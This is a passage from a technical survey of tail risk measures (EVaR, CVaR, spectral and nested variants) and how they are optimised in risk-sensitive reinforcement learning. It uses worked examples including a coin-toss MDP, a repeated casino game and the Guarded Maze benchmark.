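$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(X) = \inf_{z > 0}\ \frac{1}{z}\,\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{zX}]}{\alpha}$$

The formula comes from the Chernoff inequality, a standard bound on tail probabilities. For any z > 0, the probability that X is at least x is no more than e^(−zx) times the mean of e^(zX). Setting this bound equal to α and solving for x gives the expression after "inf". Each z yields a level that the loss reaches with probability at most α, and EVaR is the lowest of these levels. It is an upper bound on both VaR and CVaR.

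EVaR has an adversary too. Like CVaR's, it replaces each original probability p_s with a new one, q_s, but instead of the 1/α cap it has a budget for relative entropy, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$\sum_s q_s \ln\frac{q_s}{p_s} \le -\ln\alpha$$

As *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) explains, this is the source of the name. The sum is the average of ln(q_s/p_s) under the new probabilities. If no ratio exceeds 1/α, the average logarithm cannot exceed ln(1/α), which equals −ln α. EVaR's adversary can therefore make any choice that CVaR's adversary can, so EVaR is never lower than CVaR. EVaR's adversary can also multiply one probability by far more than 1/α, as long as the average logarithm stays within the limit.

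At α = 0.05 the budget is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. In the example the adversary has one number to choose, the new probability q of the catastrophe, and it raises q until the budget runs out:

$$q \ln\frac{q}{0.0001} + (1 - q)\ln\frac{1 - q}{0.9999} = 2.996$$

The solution is q ≈ 0.398, which makes the first term 0.398 × 8.29 ≈ 3.30 and the second 0.602 × (−0.508) ≈ −0.31. EVaR is therefore 10 + 0.398 × 990 ≈ 404. Minimising the original formula gives the same value, at z ≈ 0.0089.

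CVaR's adversary could raise the probability of the catastrophe only to 0.002. EVaR's raises it to almost 40%, a multiplier of nearly 4,000, so by EVaR the policy that always loses 12.5 is much the better one. The following policies all lose 10 in an ordinary episode and all have a mean loss of 10.1:

| Probability of catastrophe | Loss in catastrophe | CVaR at 0.05 | EVaR at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
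| 0.05 | 11.98 | 11.98 | 11.98 |
| 0.001 | 109 | 11.98 | 63 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 11.98 | 404 |
| 0.00005 | 1,990 | 11.98 | 741 |
| 0.00001 | 9,910 | 11.98 | 3,121 |

For a normal distribution, the two measures are much closer. At α = 0.05, EVaR is 2.45 standard deviations from the mean and CVaR is 2.06.

EVaR approaches the worst case as α falls to zero, as Delbaen (2015) notes in a comment on Ahmadi-Javid's original paper. It also equals the worst case whenever the worst outcome has a probability of α or more, so it is no better than CVaR at distinguishing a 5% chance of catastrophe from a 50% one. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti point out that any monotone measure that never falls below VaR has the same limitation. CVaR is the smallest coherent measure that depends only on the distribution and never falls below VaR.

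### Steeper weights

Coherence leaves less room for disagreement about severity than these numbers suggest. By translation invariance and positive homogeneity, any coherent measure that depends only on the distribution must score the two-outcome policy as

$$l + h(p)\,(L - l)$$

where h(p) is some effective probability between 0 and 1. Doubling the excess loss always doubles its contribution, for EVaR as much as for CVaR. What distinguishes the measures is how they inflate p. CVaR uses p/α up to a maximum of 1, a straight line through the origin, and that is why it trades probability against severity at a constant rate.

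| Measure | Effective probability when p = 0.0001 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0001 | 10.1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 0.002 | 12.0 |
| Exponential spectral measure, k = 25 | 0.0025 | 12.5 |
| Wang's measure, α = 0.05 | 0.019 | 28.8 |
| EVaR, α = 0.05 | 0.398 | 404 |
| Worst case | 1 | 1,000 |

The third row uses a weight function proportional to e^(−ku), which Dowd and colleagues examine. Its weights rise strictly as outcomes worsen, as they require, but it barely differs from CVaR here. Its value before rounding is 12.47, so it also ranks the policy with the catastrophe ahead of a certain loss of 12.5. The results are similar because its weight at the worst outcome is 25, not much more than CVaR's 20. For any spectral measure, the multiplier on a rare catastrophe can't exceed the weight at u = 0, so making the weights rise smoothly doesn't help much unless they also become very large near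 zero.

The weights γu^(γ−1), with γ between 0 and 1, do grow without limit, and they give an effective probability of p^γ. With γ = 0.5 the example scores 19.9, and with γ = 0.1 it scores 404, the same as EVaR. Dowd and colleagues reject this family as badly behaved, partly because they take a higher γ to mean more risk aversion and find that it shifts weight towards the smaller losses. They also state that the measure tends to zero as γ does, which cannot be right because the weights always add up to 1, so a certain loss of 12.5 scores 12.5 for every γ. The measure instead tends to the worst-case loss, and a smaller γ is the more cautious choice. They are still right that Acerbi's conditions allow very different attitudes to extremes and that users have to check which one they have picked.

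To narrow the choice of risk measure, Hürlimann (2004), in *Distortion Risk Measures and Economic Capital*, required a sound measure to respect a finer ordering of distributions than coherence does. He found that, under some further conditions, only a measure of Wang's and the plain mean qualify. Since the mean qualifies, the principle does not by itself require extra weight on rare catastrophes.

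### Whether the cap is a fault

CVaR's defenders usually compare it with VaR, as the Basel Committee did. Burzoni, Munari and Wang (2020) report this argument in *Adjusted Expected Shortfall*, but add that CVaR cannot distinguish between tails with the same mean because it is an average.

The cap also helps when the extremes are poorly known. Suppose the true loss in the catastrophe is 1,500 and the designer's simulator estimates it at 1,000. The error changes CVaR by 1 and EVaR by about 199, so an optimiser using EVaR would be responding largely to one uncertain number. EVaR also requires the mean of e^(zX) to be finite for some z > 0, whereas CVaR requires only a finite mean. A lognormal loss has a finite mean, but its tail is too heavy to meet EVaR's condition, so its EVaR is infinite at every tail level.

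The protection does not extend to errors in the probability. If the catastrophe is ten times likelier than the designer thought, its contribution to CVaR rises tenfold, from 1.98 to 19.8, while its contribution to EVaR rises by only a third, from 394 to 528. In practice, the probability of a rare event is often the harder quantity to estimate, and any error in it changes the event's contribution to CVaR by the same factor.

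Wang draws the opposite conclusion from poor estimates, treating uncertainty about the model as a reason to give extremes more weight. He suggests replacing the normal curve in his transform with Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails. With six degrees of freedom, one of his illustrative settings, this adjustment alone turns a probability of 1 in 10,000 into about 1 in 200. The example then scores 14.9, above 12.5, so the ranking reverses. He combined the two adjustments because he judged that his original transform still adjusted the extreme tails too little when used to set prices.

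Other critics think CVaR gives extremes too much weight. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) discusses median shortfall, which takes the median of the worst α fraction of outcomes instead of the mean. Supporters of median shortfall value its robustness to extreme observations. In the example, the median of the worst 5% is 10, so the catastrophe has no effect on the objective.

How much the cap matters also depends on who sets the scale of losses. Portfolio losses are measured in money, but in reinforcement learning the designer often chooses the penalty for a crash, and that choice can change which option CVaR favors. In this example, CVaR switches to the certain loss of 12.5 once the catastrophe's loss exceeds 1,260. If ruin is worse than its nominal loss, a designer who uses CVaR has to include the difference in the reward, because CVaR gives no extra weight to severity.

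### Catastrophes missing from the sample

All these figures are calculated from known probabilities. An agent that learns from experience has only a sample, and a batch of 400 episodes has a probability of 1 − 0.9999⁴⁰⁰, or about 4%, of containing at least one 1-in-10,000 catastrophe. In the other 96% of batches, the loss is 10 in every episode, so the sample values of CVaR, EVaR and the worst case are all 10, as any other weighted average of the losses would be.

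If the batch does contain one catastrophe, the worst 5% consists of 20 episodes and the CVaR estimate is (1000 + 19 × 10)/20 = 59.5, about five times the true value. The corresponding EVaR estimate is about 615. Without a catastrophe both estimates are 10, so the cap does make CVaR's signal less erratic than EVaR's. *Value-at-risk versus expected shortfall* (2005) makes a similar point about CVaR and VaR, that CVaR needs a larger sample for the same accuracy.

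### Lowering the tail level

The simplest response is a smaller α, which raises the multiplier:

| Tail level α | Multiplier 1/α | CVaR of the policy with the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 12.0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 19.9 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 109 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Lowering α to about 0.04 reverses the ranking against the safe policy's certain loss of 12.5, so a modest reduction in α is enough for this pair of policies. If the safe policy lost 20 per episode, then even at α = 0.01 the policy that risks the catastrophe would still rank better under CVaR.

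Lowering α leaves the shape of the weights unchanged. A policy that loses 9,910 once in 100,000 episodes has the same CVaR as one that loses 1,000 once in 10,000 at every level in the table, down to 0.0001. Only a still lower α would separate them, and a designer needs a good idea of how rare the catastrophes are to choose one. As α falls, the objective also leaves out a larger share of ordinary outcomes.

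Burzoni and colleagues keep CVaR but apply it at several levels at once. Each level has its own allowance, and the adjusted measure is the largest excess of CVaR over its allowance:

$$\max_i\,\{\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha_i} - r_i\}$$

With an allowance of 0 at α = 0.05 and 30 at α = 0.001, the policy with the catastrophe scores 109 − 30 = 79, while the certain loss still scores 12.5. Unless it reduces to ordinary CVaR, the adjusted measure is convex but not coherent, because it is not positively homogeneous. Burzoni and colleagues applied a two-level version to daily returns of the S&P 500 and NASDAQ indices from 1999 to mid-2020. It stayed close to ordinary CVaR for most of the period and rose visibly above it around 2000, in 2008 and in early 2020. This shows that the stricter limit takes effect in crises, but not that the adjusted measure predicts losses better, because it can never be lower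 than ordinary CVaR.

*Risk measures based on benchmark loss distributions* (Bignozzi, Burzoni and Munari, 2018) sets a maximum acceptable probability for each size of loss, so a designer can state directly how rare a loss of 1,000 has to be. *Risk measures based on target risk profiles* (2024) allows different kinds of risk measure at different levels.

All of these methods still need data. At α = 0.001, the tail of a 400-episode batch is 0.4 of an episode, so the CVaR estimate is the worst return in the batch. The agent would need about 30,000 episodes under the same policy to have a 95% chance of seeing the catastrophe at least once.

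## 2010 to 2011: CVaR enters sequential decision problems

The finance and insurance examples involve one decision followed by one outcome. An agent in an MDP makes many decisions, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. Dynamic programming makes this manageable by working backwards from the end of the task and keeping one value per state. This method works for the mean but not for static CVaR. By 2011 researchers could either keep static CVaR and add a number to the state, or switch to nested CVaR, which is a different objective.

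### Why the Bellman equation suits the mean

Let V(s) be the highest mean return an agent can get from state s onwards. The Bellman equation expresses it through the values of the next states s′:

$$V(s) = \max_a\, \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

The mean of the whole return is the average of the means that follow each possible next state, so one number per state is enough. Reward collected before reaching state s adds the same amount to the mean for every action, so it cannot change which action is best.

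Static CVaR doesn't decompose in this way. The worst 5% of all episodes may include every episode that reached state s after bad luck and none that reached it after good luck, so it is not made up of the worst 5% of the episodes that pass through each state. The best action in s can therefore depend on what the agent has already gained or lost.

For example, suppose an episode starts with a coin toss that pays 10 or 0, and the agent ends up in the same state either way. It then chooses between a sure 2 and a gamble that pays 12 or −6 with equal probability. At α = 0.5, its four plans compare as follows:

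| After a toss of 10 | After a toss of 0 | Returns | CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 2 | Sure 2 | 2 (50%), 12 (50%) | 2 |
| Gamble | Sure 2 | 2 (50%), 4 (25%), 22 (25%) | 2 |
| Gamble | Gamble | −6, 4, 12, 22 (25% each) | −1 |
| Sure 2 | Gamble | −6 (25%), 12 (75%) | 3 |

The best plan gambles only after a toss of 0. The episodes with that toss then make up the whole tail, so only their mean matters, and the gamble has a mean of 3. After a toss of 10, the gamble could lower the return to 4, which would put it in the tail. A policy that depends only on the current state must be the same after either toss, and its CVaR is at most 2, even if it randomises.

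### An optimal plan with a wasteful ending

*Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) illustrates the problem with a three-state MDP in Example 3.8. The example uses costs, so lower is better. In state 1, the agent can wait at no cost or move to state 3 at a cost of 0.5 and incur no further cost. If it waits, it stays in state 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise moves to state 2, where every step costs 1. The agent makes two decisions, α is 0.5, and a discount factor of 0.4 applies to the second cost.

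| Plan | Total cost if waiting goes well | Total cost if it goes badly | CVaR of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then wait again | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wait, then pay if still in state 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Pay at once | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first two plans tie for the best CVaR, because the worst half of the episodes are those in which the agent falls into state 2. But the second plan ends with a pointless payment, since an agent still in state 1 with one decision left can wait without paying and has no later step at which state 2 could hurt it. Dynamic programming relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal plan is always optimal for the situation the agent has reached, and the second plan violates this principle.

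The tie makes this a mild failure, since the agent could pick the plan that waits twice and lose nothing. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021), a study of human and animal planning, gives an example where the agent has to break its plan. From state A, it can accept a sure loss of 4 or go right, which pays 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to state B. In B, it chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.1, the tail judged from A consists exactly of the visits to B, so the CVaR of a plan that goes right is its mean in B, which is 0.7 with the gamble and 0 without it. The best plan from A therefore includes the gamble. But if the agent reaches B and applies α = 0.1 again, the gamble has a CVaR of −2 and the safe option 0, so it abandons its plan and takes the safe option.

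This is time inconsistency. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, state the underlying principle that a policy designed at the first stage should not be changed later, but call it rather vague because it doesn't specify how to judge optimality at the later stages. Shapiro (2008), in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, is more precise, requiring that an optimal decision not depend on scenarios the decision maker already knows cannot happen. The gamble in B fails this test because its justification depends on the 90% chance of a good outcome that the agent has already missed.

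### Adding the remaining threshold to the state

Bäuerle and Ott's solution starts from Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold formula. Maximising CVaR over policies π means maximising over both π and the threshold y, and the order of two maximisations doesn't matter:

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_y \Big\{\, y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\min_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(y - R)_+\big] \Big\}$$

Their version uses costs, so both searches are minimisations. For a fixed threshold y, the inner problem is to minimise the expected shortfall below y. This objective is an ordinary mean, so dynamic programming applies once the agent keeps track of how far it is from y.

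Let b be the amount the agent still needs, starting at b = y. After a reward r it needs b − r more. If there is discounting, the new value is (b − r)/γ, because later rewards count for less and the agent has to collect more of them. The pair (s, b) is an augmented state, meaning the ordinary state plus one extra number. If W(s, b) is the lowest expected shortfall from there, then

$$W(s, b) = \min_a\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[W\Big(s', \frac{b - r}{\gamma}\Big)\Big]$$

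and at the end of the episode W equals b if b is positive and zero otherwise. Bäuerle and Ott prove that no policy using the full history can do better than one that uses only s and b.

In the coin example γ is 1. When the agent has to choose, the sure 2 leaves a shortfall of (b − 2)₊, and the gamble leaves an average shortfall of ½(b − 12)₊ + ½(b + 6)₊. The gamble is better only if b is above 10. The last step is to search over y. The expression in braces rises to 2 at y = 2, stays there until y = 10, rises to its maximum of 3 at y = 12 and then falls. With y = 12, the best plan in the table is optimal: an agent that wins nothing on the toss still needs 12 and gambles, while an agent that wins 10 needs only 2 more and takes the sure 2.

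A local search over y starting at 5 would find no improvement nearby and stop at a CVaR of 2. Bäuerle and Ott warn that the outer problem is generally not convex, as in their numerical example of a repeated casino game, and that evaluating each threshold requires solving an MDP. However, the function they search is never steeper than (1 + α)/α, or 21 at α = 0.05, so the best threshold on a fine enough grid is close to optimal. The inner problem doesn't involve α, so once W is known for every b, it can be used for every tail level.

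In 2008, Shapiro had already written equations for a portfolio problem that used the investor's wealth and a fixed threshold as the state. Bäuerle and Ott extended the method to general MDPs with bounded costs, including tasks that never end, and gave conditions under which an optimal policy exists. *Controlled Markov Decision Processes with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs* (2016) later allowed unbounded costs, with a threshold chosen heuristically in advance.

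Other risk objectives also need a record of the past, as CVaR does. *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, by Bäuerle and Rieder, treats objectives that apply any increasing function to the total cost before averaging. In general, the state must then include the cost so far. The exponential function used by Howard and Matheson is an exception when costs are not discounted. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the cost so far multiplies the value of every option by the same factor and doesn't change which option is best.

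### Keeping a threshold or keeping a tail level

Shapiro (2008) also argues that carrying the threshold does not make static CVaR time-consistent. The decision maker sets the threshold at the start, considering every scenario, so later decisions still depend on scenarios that can no longer happen. In the coin example, y = 12 is the best threshold partly because half of all episodes begin with a win of 10, and an agent that won 0 on the toss still uses that threshold.

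Bäuerle and Ott reply that this depends on what the decision maker holds fixed. Suppose she expresses her risk aversion by fixing the threshold and minimises the expected shortfall below it. After each step she faces the same kind of problem with an updated threshold, and the rest of her plan remains optimal for it. If she aims for 12 and the toss pays nothing, she still needs 12 and still wants to gamble. If she instead fixes α = 0.5 and recalculates CVaR after the toss, she gets 2 for the sure payment and −6 for the gamble, so she changes her mind. Under some assumptions, the plan based on her threshold is also optimal for CVaR at some tail level.

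Under this reading, a designer who starts from "the worst 5%" must still search over thresholds, because the right threshold depends on the returns the agent can achieve. Time inconsistency may also matter less for a trained agent than for an investor. An agent that executes a fixed policy over s and b does not replan, and Shapiro notes that time-inconsistent policies can still be carried out. The problem arises when a system replans during the episode with the original α.

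### The cost of the extra state

The variable b is continuous even if the original MDP has only a few states, so a program has to round b to a grid or approximate W with a function such as a neural network. The augmented problem also gives no reward until the end of the episode, even if the original rewards are informative. This makes it harder to work out which earlier actions contributed to the outcome, as Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*.

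They also found that the usual way to solve the Bellman equation can fail in tasks without a fixed end. This method starts from a guess for W and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each application multiplies the guess by γ and adds no reward, so any bounded guess shrinks to zero everywhere. The correct W is unbounded, since the shortfall grows without limit as b does. Bäuerle and Ott's proof of convergence holds only for starting guesses from a narrow class of functions, and Muni and colleagues see no clear way to enforce that restriction when a neural network represents W.

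Their repair pays the agent at each step for reducing its shortfall:

$$\tilde r = b_+ - (b - r)_+$$

In the coin example with y = 12, a toss of 10 now gives an immediate reward of 10, because the shortfall drops from 12 to 2. Gains beyond the threshold add no reward. Over an episode, the discounted rewards add up to the initial shortfall minus the final one. The initial shortfall is fixed, so the best policy is unchanged. The new value function is bounded, and value iteration converges to it from any bounded initial guess.

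The grid still adds computation. If its spacing is Δ, the error in CVaR is at most γΔ/((1 − γ)α), which is 380Δ for γ = 0.95 and α = 0.05. With rewards between −1 and 1, b ranges from −20 to 20, so guaranteeing an error below 1 would take about 15,000 grid points for every original state. This is a worst-case figure. Muni and colleagues used 5,000 points in an experiment with a robot crossing cratered terrain, and for most tail levels, learning from samples closely matched the solution calculated from the known model. They tested only problems small enough to store in a table.

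The augmented state was still standard in 2026. *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (2026) uses it to study how quickly an agent can learn a good CVaR policy. The paper notes that the environment doesn't have to change, because the algorithm can track b. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies the augmented state to rewards inferred from human feedback, and *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) extends it to a wider family of static objectives.

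### Nested CVaR

The alternative is to choose an objective that fits dynamic programming. Andrzej Ruszczyński did this in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), which a journal published in 2010. He defined a class of risk measures that act on one transition at a time and derived dynamic programming equations for them, with solution methods for both finite and unending tasks. With CVaR as the one-step measure, the equation is

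$$V(s) = \max_a \big\{\, r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(V(s')\big) \big\}$$

Iterated CVaR changes the ordinary Bellman equation only by replacing the mean with CVaR. The best action depends on the current state alone, and the agent never has a reason to abandon its plan. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) credits the idea to Hardy and Wirch in 2004. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, cite the central result that every time-consistent measure of this kind is a chain of one-step measures, so consistency requires some such nesting.

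The drawback is that caution compounds. Suppose a task has two independent steps, each of which gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 with probability 0.05. At α = 0.05 the two objectives weight the possible returns very differently:

| Return | Probability | Weight in static CVaR | Weight in nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9025 | 0 | 0 |
| −90 | 0.095 | 95% | 0 |
| −200 | 0.0025 | 5% | 100% |

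Static CVaR is −95.5. Nested CVaR averages the worst 5% of outcomes at the second step, which gives −100, then does the same at the first step, for a total of −200. This total depends entirely on an event with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. In the adversarial formulation of CVaR, the adversary can multiply probabilities by 20 at each step, and so by 400 over both steps.

Under nested CVaR, adding favourable steps can therefore make a task look worse. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, consider steps that each pay 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. At α = 0.1, a single step has a CVaR of −1. Over four steps, static CVaR rises to about 0.88 because gains offset losses, while nested CVaR falls to −4. In another example, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it survives a series of steps, each with a 5% chance of ending the episode. At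 α = 0.1, nested CVaR raises that 5% to 50%, so every extra step halves the value of the reward. The meaning of α thus depends on how many steps the designer divides the task into.

Nested CVaR can change behaviour drastically. In the problem with states A and B, Gagne and Dayan add a chain of three unlikely transitions from B, each with probability 0.1, that ends in a loss of 5. The probability of this loss is 0.001 from B and 0.0001 from A, so it lowers static CVaR by about 0.005. Nested CVaR propagates the −5 back to A, and the agent accepts the sure loss of 4 to avoid it.

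They also simulated a small grid with exits worth 3 and −2 and a lava pit worth −15. At α = 0.18, the agent with nested CVaR quit at the start, the agent with static CVaR always headed for the better exit, and an agent that reapplied CVaR to the full remaining return in every state turned back when it slipped towards the lava. The three behaved more alike at much higher or lower values of α. The static policy came from a method that tracks a risk level instead of a threshold. Later work showed that this method can miss the optimum.

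However, Iancu and colleagues prove that applying CVaR repeatedly can give either a higher or a lower value than applying it once, so nested CVaR is not always more cautious than static CVaR. Suppose, for example, that a fair coin decides between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays −10 with probability 0.25 and 10 otherwise. At α = 0.5, the CVaR of the gamble alone is 0, so both branches are worth 0 and nested CVaR is 0. Static CVaR is −2.5, because the worst half of all outcomes consists of all the −10s and some of the zeros.

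Nested CVaR is therefore hard to interpret, and it is often harsh. Iancu and colleagues write that the result bears no immediate relation to the original measure, and that managers they spoke to felt such assessments could be "overly conservative". *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* also describes it as harder to interpret than static CVaR. Its advantages are that it is simpler to compute and accounts for risk at every step. As *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* explains, static CVaR may let an agent enter catastrophic states as long as the risk to its total reward stays acceptable. That may be tolerable for a trading account, but less so for a robot working near people, unless the reward already reflects the full harm.

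### CVaR of a single step in the long run

A third objective suits systems that run indefinitely, such as a factory or a power store. Long-run CVaR looks at the reward from a single step once the system has settled into steady operation, and averages the worst α fraction of those rewards. The threshold formula works here without an augmented state. For a fixed threshold v, the designer replaces each reward r with

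$$v - \frac{1}{\alpha}(v - r)_+$$

and maximises its long-run average, which is an ordinary problem on the original states. The threshold applies to each step separately, so the agent doesn't need to remember what it has collected. The difficulty lies in finding v, because the best threshold is the VaR of the per-step reward, which changes with the policy.

*Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces recent work on optimising the long-run CVaR of per-step reward. Xia and colleagues developed a method in 2023 for systems with known probabilities. In 2025 Rojas and Lee proved that their method, RED, can learn the optimal long-run CVaR from experience if, among other conditions, it updates all state-action pairs in a balanced way. Wang and colleagues drop the balance requirement, but they prove only that the policy converges to a local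 optimum if it gets close enough to one late in training. In their tests on machine replacement and energy storage, their method came closer on average to the best CVaR than RED did. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) studies the VaR of the same reward. Dynamic programming cannot directly maximise either measure.

Long-run CVaR does not depend on the order of events. A factory with one bad day in every 20 has the same long-run CVaR as one with 20 bad days in a row in every 400, if the bad days are equally costly. For a company that can absorb one bad day but not 20 in a row, the CVaR of the total cost over a longer period is more relevant.

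## The choice of alpha: what it ignores and when the best policy changes

Static, nested and long-run CVaR all require the designer to choose a tail level. That level determines how much extra weight CVaR can give a rare loss and how much of the return distribution counts.

### Nothing above the cutoff counts

Suppose policy A returns 0 in the worst 5% of episodes and 100 in the rest, while policy B returns 1 every time. At α = 0.05, A has a CVaR of 0 and B has a CVaR of 1. An agent that maximises CVaR therefore chooses B and gives up 94 points of average return for one point in the tail. Raising A's 100 to a million would not change the ranking. Any policy with the same worst 5% ties with A, even one that returns only 2 in the rest.

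The ranking of A and B also depends on where the cutoff falls. At α = 0.051, the tail includes a small fraction of A's good episodes, which raises A's CVaR to 0.1/0.051, or about 1.96, and puts A above B. The ranking switches at α = 5/99, or about 0.0505.

Ties between policies are common in sequential problems. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) showed that several policies can reach the optimal CVaR in the same MDP. Once an agent has been lucky enough that nothing it does next can put the episode in the tail, its choice of actions no longer affects CVaR, and the algorithm determines what it does. The paper found that one existing method plans for the worst case in these situations, which is more cautious than CVaR requires.

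This indifference matters less for a bank's capital figure. Capital is there to absorb losses, and higher profits in good years do not reduce the amount needed to survive a bad one. The bank's owners also want it to make a profit in ordinary years, and the capital rules only limit how it does so. Uryasev's index-tracking study similarly used CVaR as a limit and tracking error as the objective.

An agent with CVaR as its only objective has no such second incentive. Rigter and colleagues give the example of a shop that orders less stock, which protects it when demand is weak but lowers its average profit. In some tasks, the best CVaR may come from doing nothing. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that any task where a risk-averse policy is worth finding should have one with a better CVaR than doing nothing. Whether a task meets this condition also depends on α.

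### Adding the mean back

The usual reply is to maximise a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR:

$$\omega\,\mathbb{E}[R] + (1 - \omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R), \qquad 0 \le \omega \le 1$$

Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, treat this "mean-CVaR" as a special case of a spectral risk measure. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) gives every quantile a weight of ω and adds (1 − ω)/α to those in the worst α fraction. The weights never increase as outcomes improve, so the mixture is still coherent. With any positive ω, A ranks above C. However, the mixture responds less strongly than CVaR to rare catastrophes. At α = 0.05 and ω = 0.5, the largest multiplier on a rare loss is 10.5 instead of 20.

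The extra parameter, ω, has no natural scale. A scores higher than B once ω exceeds 1/95, or about 0.011. Between the earlier bold and cautious policies, each with ten equally likely returns, the bold one scores higher at α = 0.2 only if ω is above 0.96. Setting ω to 0.5 therefore gives the same choice as the mean in the first comparison but the same choice as CVaR in the second.

Rigter and colleagues object that a weighted sum may sacrifice CVaR for a better mean. They also discuss maximising the mean subject to a minimum CVaR, but think it may be hard to find a threshold that is achievable and produces the desired caution. In the example, a minimum CVaR of 0 selects A and a minimum of 0.5 selects B. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that both approaches solve a different problem from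 maximising CVaR alone.

Rigter and colleagues propose using the mean only to break ties. Their agent first finds the best CVaR, then chooses the policy with the best mean among those that achieve it. This needs no extra parameter and lets the agent take more risks once a bad result can no longer affect the CVaR. In four test domains, including a road network with journey times based on traffic-sensor data, the method improved the mean without worsening CVaR. However, it builds on a planning method that can miss the optimal CVaR, so the policies it found may not have had the best CVaR available. Tie-breaking also helps only when CVaRs are exactly equal, so it ranks A above C but still chooses B over A because B's CVaR is one point better.

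### Twelve levels of caution in a casino

Bäuerle and Ott used a repeated casino game to show how the best policy changes with α. A gambler starts with 5 units and plays five rounds, winning each with probability 0.8. In each round she can bet any whole number of units up to her current capital, and she gains or loses the amount she bets. Every bet is favourable, so betting everything every round gives the highest mean final capital.

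They computed the best policy at 12 tail levels and simulated each policy 100,000 times. The table shows seven of them. The CVaR columns give their estimates for the gambler's final capital, with their levels converted to tail fractions. The last column follows from these estimates, because at least 15% of runs must have ended with nothing if the worst 15% average zero.

| Level the policy is best for | CVaR at 0.877 | CVaR at 0.508 | CVaR at 0.124 | CVaR at 0.025 | Runs ending with nothing |
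|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.877 | 36.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 67% |
| 0.716 | 19.35 | 11.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 25–34% |
| 0.508 | 17.65 | 12.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 15–19% |
| 0.416 | 17.18 | 12.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 19–25% |
| 0.339 | 9.91 | 9.13 | 4.18 | 0.00 | 2.5–8% |
| 0.124 | 6.82 | 6.68 | 5.70 | 2.16 | under 2.5% |
| 0.025 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | none |

At α = 0.877 the gambler still bets everything in every round. She finishes with 160 if she wins all five, which happens about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and with nothing otherwise. At α = 0.025 she never bets, although the odds are heavily in her favour, so she always finishes with 5. Between these two values, the range of final capital narrows as α falls.

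Lowering α from 0.716 to 0.416 reduces the policy's CVaR at 0.877, which is close to a plain average, by only about 2 units. Lowering α a little further, to 0.339, reduces that CVaR by another 7. Overall, ruin becomes less likely as the gambler becomes more cautious, as Bäuerle and Ott report, but their figures imply that the policy for 0.416 ends in ruin slightly more often than the policy for 0.508. CVaR depends on the average of the tail, so a lower α does not guarantee a lower probability of ruin.

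Setting α too high or too low can lead to a worse policy. If the gambler cares about the worst half of outcomes, the best policy gives her a CVaR of 12.31, while the policy for α = 0.877 gives her 0 and never betting gives her 5. The way the best policy changes with α also affects algorithm design. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives a small MDP in which no single policy that tracks a risk level is optimal for every starting α.

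### The Guarded Maze

In the Guarded Maze, a common test for CVaR methods, an agent chooses between a short risky path and a long safe one. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues designed it as an 8 × 8 grid with walls. The agent starts at a random point in the lower-left quarter and moves one step at a time, with some random error. It loses 1 point per step for the first 32 steps. Reaching the target earns 16 points and ends the episode, which lasts at most 160 steps.

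The short path crosses a zone where a guard is present with probability 0.2. If present, the guard charges a fee drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 32. The agent observes only its own position, so it can't check for the guard before choosing a path. The average fee is 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points, which is less than the points lost by taking the detour, so the short path has the higher mean return.

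The CVaR of the fee is its average in the worst α fraction of crossings. If α is at least 0.2, this tail contains every crossing with a guard. Those crossings contribute 6.4 in total and the rest of the tail contributes nothing, so the CVaR is 6.4/α.

If α is below 0.2, the tail contains only the highest fees. The cutoff v is the fee that the guard exceeds with probability α:

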